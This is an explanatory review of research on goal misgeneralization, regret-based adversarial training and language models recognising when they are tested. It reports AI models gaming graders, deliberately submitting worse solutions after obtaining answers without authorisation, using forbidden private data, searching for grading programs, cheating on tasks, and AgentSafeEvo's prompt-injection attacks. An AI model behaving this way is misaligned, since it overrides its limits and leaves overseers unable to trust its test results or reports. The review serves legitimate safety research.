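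Brown and Young's results further support describing agents as having goals, or at least preferences. They gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose in other pairs 89.73% of the time. Training had not required this consistency. When the researchers retrained an agent to reach a different object, it still valued features of the first one. Each agent came from a single training run in a simple maze, but the result suggests that varied training at a late stage may not replace what a system learned earlier.

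### Language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models provide less direct evidence, because none compares the goals a model learns with and without decisive variety in training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target in a text grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance. But when the grid contained a key and no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its original training data. An agent can evidently ignore irrelevant changes and still pursue a proxy, though this one did little harm, since the model reached the target in 98.9% of those runs.

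Arghal and colleagues also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal an agent's goal, because a bad move may come from a mistaken belief. They trained a separate network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself and the target. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure by teaching a small language model to play two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the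 same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but it refused them because training had selected the Alice character.

Varying the questions wouldn't have helped, because the model's behaviour depended on the label. Varying the label may not be enough either. In a version with six labels, the researchers prepared the model so that training on any three of them made it refuse the other three. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has, but since the researchers planted these behaviours, it doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything similar.

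Decisive variety also can't fix a reward that is wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models in text versions of simple grid games whose visible reward differed from what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

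## Can training search for the situations that expose a wrong goal?

It can, if the training program can build those situations and the reward is correct in them. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because somebody already knew that the coin's position mattered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (July 2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need that knowledge. A second program, called the adversary, looks for levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could have, and the agent then trains on those levels.

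### Regret and distinguishing levels

A low score doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because some levels are hard and a few are impossible. *Regret* corrects for this by comparing the agent's score with the best possible score on the same level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns on level $\theta$. If walls surround a piece of cheese, an agent that fails to reach it has a regret of zero, since no policy could do better. If the cheese is worth 1 point and within easy reach, an agent that ignores it has a regret of nearly 1.

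The paper classifies levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is perfect at the proxy is also perfect at the intended goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is perfect at the proxy falls short of the best possible reward by more than a set amount, $C$. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment. The most worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

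Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. The alternative, called *minimax expected regret*, looks for the policy whose regret on its worst level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$$

### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper's two main theorems concern policies within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and $\Lambda$ stands for a mix of levels.

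The first theorem is about average reward. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

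The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. Suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, nine deployment levels in ten are, and training accepts any policy within 0.005 of the best average. The best possible reward is 1 on every level. One policy pursues the proxy flawlessly and earns nothing in distinguishing levels, while another pursues the intended goal but is slightly clumsy everywhere:

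| Policy | Average in training | Worst regret | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless, wrong goal | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clumsy, right goal | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

Both policies have acceptable average scores in training, and the one with the wrong goal scores slightly higher. If one training level in 100 distinguished the two goals, that policy's average would drop to 0.99 and training would reject it.

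The second theorem is about worst-case regret. If a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then for every mix of levels $\Lambda$,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

A policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret on any of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum can lose at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever levels it meets in deployment. In the illustration, only the clumsy policy satisfies this condition.

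This guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors and the game ends when the mouse opens either. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least one half, so the theorem allows the agent to lose up to half a point in other levels, even ones where it could do perfectly. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain that once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible, and the agent may stop improving elsewhere. They propose a refined objective to address this.

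### How the adversary chooses levels

In *unsupervised environment design*, an adversary chooses the training levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the term, along with an adversary rewarded for regret rather than for the agent's failures alone. Google Research's article about the work, *PAIRED*, describes an adversary rewarded only for failures, which built a maze with an unreachable goal that taught the agent nothing. In the PAIRED method, a second agent attempts the same maze, and the adversary's reward is the regret, meaning the difference between the two agents' scores, so it gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve.

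Abdel Sadek and colleagues used simpler adversaries, which keep a store of useful levels. They compared three ways of training. Plain domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed mix and trains the agent on all of them. Prioritized level replay, in the version from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), draws from the same mix but works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of new levels and let the agent play them without learning from them.
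2. Estimate the agent's regret on each, and keep the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates seen so far.
3. In about a third of rounds, skip the new levels, train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

Prioritized replay can repeat a rare level many times, but only after encountering it. ACCEL, a method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes new levels. After each round of training on stored levels, it applies a series of small random edits to each one (12 per level in these experiments), estimates the agent's regret on the edited copies and stores those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, the edits could add a wall or move the mouse's starting point but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from an existing one, but the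 first had to appear by chance.

Both methods need to know the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible reward. The researchers tried two estimates:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}=\text{highest reward so far on the level}-\text{recent average}$$

$$\hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}}=\text{true best possible reward}-\text{recent average}$$

The max-latest estimate works in any game. The oracle estimate needs a separate program that solves each level exactly. That is easy when the answer is the shortest path to a piece of cheese, but few real tasks have such a solver.

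### Three maze tasks

The researchers built three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid, based on the earlier maze and key experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They report the results as graphs, so the thresholds for plain randomization are approximate:

| Task | Non-distinguishing level | Distinguishing level | Share that plain randomization needed |
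|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still had the skill to do well on non-distinguishing levels. But on distinguishing levels, they went to the corner, went to the dish or carried more keys than they could use, because they had learned the wrong goal.

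Regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with less. ACCEL with the oracle estimate did well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000. Prioritized replay with the max-latest estimate was the least robust regret-based method overall. In most cases, the adversary sampled distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mix, consistent with the theory.

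Some agents trained with regret still had blind spots. When the researchers kept a maze's walls fixed and moved the cheese from square to square, these agents failed to collect it from some squares.

Regret-based training took about twice as long, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 for the two cheese tasks, because the agent also has to play levels it doesn't learn from. But the extra training time doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In the dish task, extending plain randomization to 1.5 billion steps helped when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but when such levels were rarer, it still didn't match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

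The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these tasks, and Langosco and colleagues found 2% sufficient in CoinRun. They also depend on how noticeable the proxy is. The researchers had made the dish conspicuous by repeating its position in six layers of the agent's input, while the cheese had only one. When each had one layer, even plain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding layers for the dish made plain randomization much more likely to fail but barely affected the regret-based methods. This fits the first theorem, which shows that a wrong goal can survive training on average reward but not that it will.

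### Wrong estimates of regret

Keys and chests was the exception. ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse there than plain randomization, and the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels.

The likely cause is an estimate that misses the agent's mistakes. In a level with three chests, for example, an agent may be so busy collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. The max-latest estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so it puts the regret at zero, although two more chests were available. The adversary then discards a level the agent needs. In the cheese tasks, an agent may reach the cheese once by chance, which reveals what it has been missing, but it is much less likely to open three scarce chests quickly by chance. ACCEL was probably affected more than prioritized replay because it also edits the levels that the estimate wrongly favours.

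The oracle estimate removed the problem in this task, so the weakness lies in measuring regret rather than in the objective. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and get worse at it as environments grow. Their estimate did better, especially in large environments.

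Some researchers have stopped estimating regret and look for "learnability" instead. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This avoids impossible levels, but it could miss a firmly learned wrong goal. An agent that always runs to the corner fails whenever the cheese is far from it, so those levels would have a learnability of zero even though the agent's regret on them is at its maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and they think it might help.

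### When training contains no distinguishing levels

If $\alpha$ is zero, prioritized replay has no distinguishing levels to find, and ACCEL cannot create any if its edits never separate the goal from the proxy. So the researchers tried ACCEL with edits that could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization in all three tasks with either estimate of regret, even though the original mix had no such levels.

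This success is less surprising than it sounds, because plain randomization would also work if the designer used the same program, which moves the cheese at random, to generate ordinary training levels. The search is more useful when a generator can change hundreds of things and only a few rare combinations matter. The designer still has to make the relevant change possible, but doesn't have to recognize that it matters or guess how often to include it.

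Levels that only partly separate the cheese from the corner can sometimes be enough to teach the intended goal. In another version of the corner task, the distinguishing levels put the cheese only in a limited region around the corner. Agents trained by regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while those trained by plain randomization scored poorly for every region size.

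Timing may also matter. Brown and Young found that when an agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, such as a colour, the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. A proxy learned early might similarly hinder learning of the intended goal, although the reward changed in their experiment and never did in the maze tasks.

### Why the levels don't have to be realistic

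An adversary that maximizes regret chooses levels regardless of whether they could occur in real use. It may place the cheese at the end of a winding corridor with the dish beside the mouse, or surround three chests with useless keys. These levels are useful because the right and wrong goals lead to different results in them. By the second theorem, a policy with little regret on every such level also has little regret on any realistic mix of them.

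This could help with Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, which learned before the pandemic to book restaurants. If its designers had built a simulated city in which restaurants can close, an adversary could have discovered that the assistant does badly when they all close at once. The designers wouldn't have had to predict a pandemic, and the adversary could have tried this case even though it would have looked absurd in 2019.

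A situation can be strange or difficult without exposing a wrong goal, though. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the regret-seeking adversary with one that simply minimized the agent's reward, in most runs about 80% of the levels it stored for the corner task were impossible, compared with about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels the generator normally produced. The agents failed even on non-distinguishing levels. *PROWL* (2026) reports a related problem in training a world model for Minecraft. Its adversary looked for situations that the model predicted badly, and when the researchers gave it too much freedom, it found them mainly by swinging the camera around wildly. Training on those recordings did little to improve the model in other situations.

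### What the search cannot find

The second theorem applies to every mix of levels that the generator can produce, but not to levels it can't produce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same set of best policies in every training situation, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. An adversary cannot help in this case, because a best policy for either goal has no regret on any available level.

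The same limit applies to regime cues. A policy that seeks the cheese in every maze the generator can build has no regret in training, whatever it does in a building that looks real. Maximizing regret therefore does not push the adversary to make its levels look more like deployment. The search remedies proxy cues, but it remedies regime cues only when the generator can reproduce them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, and they admit that reward functions may well be wrong in such rare cases. A wrong reward could do more harm under this method than under plain randomization, because the adversary uses the same reward to measure regret. If the scheduling assistant still earned points for restaurant bookings during a lockdown, the adversary would concentrate on situations where the assistant sensibly refused to book, and training would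 teach it to stop refusing.

One possible response is to allow for errors in the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a language model choosing among responses to a prompt. If $\hat r$ lists the estimated rewards of the responses, the method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over every list $\hat r+\Delta$ whose total error is at most $\delta$:

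$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\delta}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\hat r+\Delta)$$

The adversary here changes the reward instead of the level. The method needs a limit on how wrong the reward can be, and that limit is hard to set for a situation nobody has thought of.

### Adversaries for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to use similar searches for language models. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies as code, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) has a model read summaries of its own failures after each stage of training and propose new settings for the program that generates its tasks. Both projects mainly aim to make agents more capable.

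*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to safety. One copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, acts as the attacker and generates a user's request, a set of tools and their results, with malicious content hidden among them. Another copy, the defender, attempts each task several times. A larger model scores each attempt, adding or subtracting 1 point for safety and 1 point for doing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

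The attacker is therefore rewarded for low scores, like the adversary that filled its store with impossible mazes. The scoring reduces the danger of impossible tasks, because the defender earns full marks for safely refusing a request that is entirely harmful. If the defender could earn 2 points on every task, the tasks with the lowest scores would also have the highest regret. This is no longer true when the attacker invents a legitimate job that the available tools can't do.

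Wang and colleagues also give more weight to tasks on which the defender's attempts received different scores. This favours tasks the defender can learn from, but, like learnability, it may miss tasks on which the defender fails in the same way every time, because those attempts all receive the same score.

The search lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests. The rate was 49.1% for the original model, 31.0% after training against an attacker that didn't learn, 22.9% when the attacker learned too, and 17.8% with the weighting added. The fixed attacker also produced new tasks throughout training, so the further improvement came from the attacker's adapting to the defender, not just from new tasks. But the final attacker still succeeded in 49.8% of its attempts against the final defender, so training was far from producing a policy with no bad cases.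 The tests also measured only whether the agent behaved safely, so they don't show which goal it had learned.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a distinguishing level, and it involves no separate attacker. Qwen3.6-27B wrote pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the agent has permission to act. The right response changes with that fact, so a model that always refuses or always complies fails one of the two. The program also kept a pair only if the model got at least one of the dilemmas wrong, a crude version of searching for regret.

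Training on 14,274 of these prompts reduced the model's score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, a test of agents that use tools, from 22.6 to 14.8. A simpler method, which trained the model on answers it gave after reading the same written principles, did less well. But its prompts lacked several other features besides the pairing, so it is unclear how much the decisive facts contributed.

*SIGMA* also shows that the results depend heavily on the reward, which came from the model judging its own answers. When reinforcement learning rewarded only agreement with the general principles, the AgentHarm score rose to 26.7, worse than before training. Adding a checklist written for each dilemma lowered the score to 14.9.

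## Does training on artificial tasks teach language models to recognise tests?

Training on artificial tasks seems to teach language models to recognise tests, although they can already tell tests from ordinary conversations to some extent before such training begins. Later training makes them say more often that they might be in a test. In one OpenAI model, this happened during ordinary capability training that included no alignment tasks. This is a problem for the proposal to train in unrealistic environments, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has learned to rely on a regime cue.

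### How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests

The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a public account of the model's safety testing, includes results from the company and from two outside groups that tested an early version.

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, a model that acts out invented scenarios much as Petri does. In about 13% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along or remarked that something looked like a test. In one, a simulated user stated a strong political opinion, then switched to the opposite one each time Sonnet 4.5 gave a balanced reply. After the third reversal, Sonnet 4.5 answered that people don't change their minds like that and that it thought the user was testing it.

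The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted how often models made unprompted remarks about testing in scenarios where they find out that they may be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two groups used different scenarios, so one group's figures can't be compared with the other's.

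A model can mention tests more often without getting better at recognising them. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when the Institute asked it directly to sort situations into tests and real use, so it had probably just become more inclined to mention tests. Anthropic adds that most of the scenarios it remarked on would also have looked suspicious to a human reader, and that the model didn't comment on many less obvious ones.

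Apollo also noticed that the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning mentioned a test, and couldn't rule out that this explained some of the model's good results. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, went a little further and reported that the model appeared to use this awareness to be on its best behaviour. To check that, researchers need to know what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

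### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic investigated this question by changing the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable topic. The researchers then gave the same prompts to the finished model and to a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

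Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those whose activity had increased most on tests of misconduct. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" had increased more than any other on a set of honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The researchers measured activity on that set only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the increase. The activity of the model's features had barely changed on ordinary documents.

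They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor. A language model gives every possible next word a score, $z$, and the researchers sampled words using

$$z_{\text{exaggerated}}=z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha=1$, the exaggerated model differs from the old one twice as much as the real new model does. It mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in one scenario where the normal Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that the normal model was sometimes inclined to interpret a scenario as a test without saying so.

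Finally, they suppressed 14 patterns of activity that seemed related to tests or fiction, one at a time. One pattern, for instance, was the difference between the model's activations on a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and on one introducing a real scenario. The results on three sets of tests were as follows:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misconduct, normal | Misconduct, suspicion suppressed | Misconduct, Sonnet 4 |
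|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing randomly chosen features caused no misconduct on the honeypots, so general disruption of the network is unlikely to explain the increase. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective patterns, and most of the others produced between 0% and 5%.

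On the honeypots, suspicion of being tested could explain much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4, but it explains very little of the improvement on research sabotage. Suppressing this suspicion affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more than the finished model. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on suspicion.

The misconduct was mostly compliance with harmful instructions. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and had access to private user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but when the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects instead that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. The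 company can't rule out less interesting explanations, such as that suppression made the model reason less carefully, or that the patterns partly represented ethical behaviour itself.

A model that applies its principles mainly in contrived situations will look safer in testing than it is in use, even if there is no intent to deceive.

### Removing the imitation tests from training

Training on scenarios that resemble alignment tests is a likely cause. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the honeypots in the table. A model rewarded for refusing to delete evidence in contrived office dramas could learn never to delete evidence, or it could learn to refuse only when the situation looks contrived. If all the training scenarios are contrived, both rules earn the same reward, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun's training levels.

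Anthropic expected a connection with its expanded training against behaviours like those in the tests, though it didn't claim to know the whole cause. When its staff reviewed what the model had written during training, they found similar remarks, mostly in environments about high-stakes alignment problems. A smaller review of capability tests found none.

Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, provided a partial test of this explanation. According to its *System Card* (2025), the developers never trained it on anything resembling a honeypot. They instead used conversations in which an unethical solution to a user's problem would be convenient. To reduce test recognition, they only removed material they suspected of encouraging it. They didn't train the model against mentioning tests, which could have taught it to keep quiet about them.

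An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose as training continued, and the finished model roughly matched Sonnet 4.5. Honeypots in training therefore can't be necessary for a model to mention tests this often.

Anthropic hypothesises that the remaining cause was training the model to think about why a user might be asking for something. A model that learns to look for motives behind a strange request will sometimes conclude that it is being tested. If this is right, the developers removed the artificial scenarios but kept other training that leads to the same suspicion. The habit also helps the model spot people with bad intentions, so removing it would have a drawback.

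Removing honeypots may still have helped. When Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, misconduct rose only slightly and only in some tests. In the automated audits, suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic judged that awareness influenced behaviour noticeably less than in Sonnet 4.5, though it used somewhat different tests and patterns for the two models. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing honeypots.

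Another experiment suggests that Opus 4.5 associated some situations with grading. The researchers had the model write the *user's* next message in a test conversation. Sometimes the imaginary user said this was a test, and in rare cases the message contained instructions for grading the conversation.

### Reasoning about graders during ordinary training

The March 2026 OpenAI study mentioned in the opening section provides stronger evidence that alignment tests are not the only source. The researchers examined a phase of o3's training that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

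Metagaming is a broader category than evaluation awareness. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it reaches no conclusion about whether it is being trained, tested or used by a customer. Its guess about the grader can also be wrong.

During this phase, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training tasks included no alignment scenarios. It never said this in capability tests. But metagaming became more common in both kinds of test, and OpenAI reports similar increases in more recent models.

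Two checks make simple explanations less likely. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the model was probably not mentioning graders more only because it was writing longer chains of reasoning. The researchers also compared two versions of a question-and-answer test. In the first, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, and in the second that a low score will. Remarks about evaluation increased only in the first, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, so it had not just picked up a habit of talking about tests everywhere.

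The model's behaviour changed as well as its words, and it searched its environment more often for a grading program. It also adopted odd terms for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which the researchers found only through extensive reading. It used "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a loose label for anything to do with deception or evaluation. That label suggests that some of what it had learned about tests came from text about AI safety, though the text alone wouldn't explain why it used these ideas more as training continued.

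Metagaming didn't make o3 better behaved. In a test where it could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, o3 considered more and more possible forms of oversight in its reasoning as the training phase went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, usually behaved well when it mentioned a test. A model that tries to satisfy a grader behaves well only if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and o3 had not yet had the safety training that might have taught it to expect this.

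The later safety training had uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberately poor scores | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether its apparent success on log falsification came from the model learning to care about honest logs or learning not to write down its thoughts about graders. Training aimed directly at scheming has a similar drawback. It cut scheming thirtyfold, but situational awareness also increased, according to the summary of *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

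Some of what the study counts as metagaming may be ordinary attention to what good work means. Somebody has to decide which thoughts lie outside "the story of the task", and the model has only the text to judge from. A programmer who asks for working code, for example, probably wants the model to think about how people will check it. OpenAI describes metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. The category's unclear boundary does not explain the rise in metagaming over training as easily, because the researchers applied the same measures to the same tests throughout.

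In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker expects this to happen by default to any developer who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

### What a model represents and what it says

Most of these figures count statements, so they miss any suspicion that a model doesn't express. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points out that if a model mentions a test in 20% of runs, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80%.

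In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal signs with statements in six models whose weights are public. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair were alike except that one, $x_i^+$, suggested a real user and the other, $x_i^-$, suggested an evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer after the model reads prompt $x$, the average difference gives a direction, and any new prompt gets a score according to how far its activations point that way:

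$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^+)-a(x_i^-)\big),\qquad s(x)=a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A high score means that the prompt looks like real use to the model. The researchers tested the scores on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and on questions from MASK, a published honesty test. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen user message scored higher than a randomly chosen MASK question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many layers did worse, and some did worse than chance.

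The models rarely mentioned a test in their answers. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts strategically). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0.

The internal score also barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. The strongest correlation in any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models the best correlation was no higher than random directions could produce. A developer who discards every run in which the model mentions a test may therefore keep many in which it registered the same cues without mentioning a test.

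The direction can still affect what the models write about tests. The researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluation" end while the models answered. The average grade rose by as much as 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, and the results for Qwen3-32B were erratic. Unlike Anthropic's experiments, this experiment doesn't show whether the models would also behave better.

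Two of the models, from the Olmo family, have public versions from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when awareness appears. These are the percentages of answers with any sign of it:

| Version | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After imitating example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 2.5% | 3.8% |
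| After training to reason at length | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models could already separate tests from real use internally, though less well than the later versions. The largest change came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, a stage that used no reward or grader. After that, the internal direction hardly moved. The jump in statements about being tested is harder to interpret, because the base models answered without a separate reasoning stage and so had less opportunity to comment.

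The paper also concludes that pushing the activations has a larger effect after each stage of training. This is true of the 7B model, but in the 32B model the effect was strongest in the base version.

A more basic limitation is that benchmark questions differ from messages to ChatGPT in topic, length and style. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction reflects only those differences, but a model that has only learned what exam questions look like could still do well here. Recognising exam questions would be enough to provide a regime cue, even if the model has no concept of being tested.

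### Do models pursue the grader's approval or follow habits?

If training rewards a model for working out what a grader will score highly, the model might keep doing that everywhere, or it might learn habits that appear only when a situation resembles a graded exercise. Through the summer of 2026, researchers and users argued about which of these happens. The answer affects how much anyone should worry about a model that looks fine in daily use.

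Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide the best evidence that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs about the grader and left the task alone:

1. They wrote a set of false documents implying, for example, that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They then wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
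2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

In one task, the model has to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The measure of interest is the difference

$$P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards finishing})-P(\text{break}\mid\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model with a fixed habit would score about zero, because both copies face the same task. A version of o3 from early in its capability training broke the promise 40% of the time in one condition and 24% in the other, a difference of 16 points. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a difference of 78 points.

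The same thing happened even with trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotes in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late versions sided with the grader against users or developers more than the early ones did, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed little over training. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

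Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may recognise a preference in the prompt as a test. When they stated the conflict openly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the way the user preferred.

They also cite behaviour that is hard to describe as a fixed habit. In a case from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

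People who favour the other view point to everyday use. The evaluator METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its software tasks because the model cheated so much, yet some programmers who use it daily report that they never see it cheat. If it looked for a grader in every conversation, it would waste a lot of time searching for answer keys that don't exist, and few people would pay for it.

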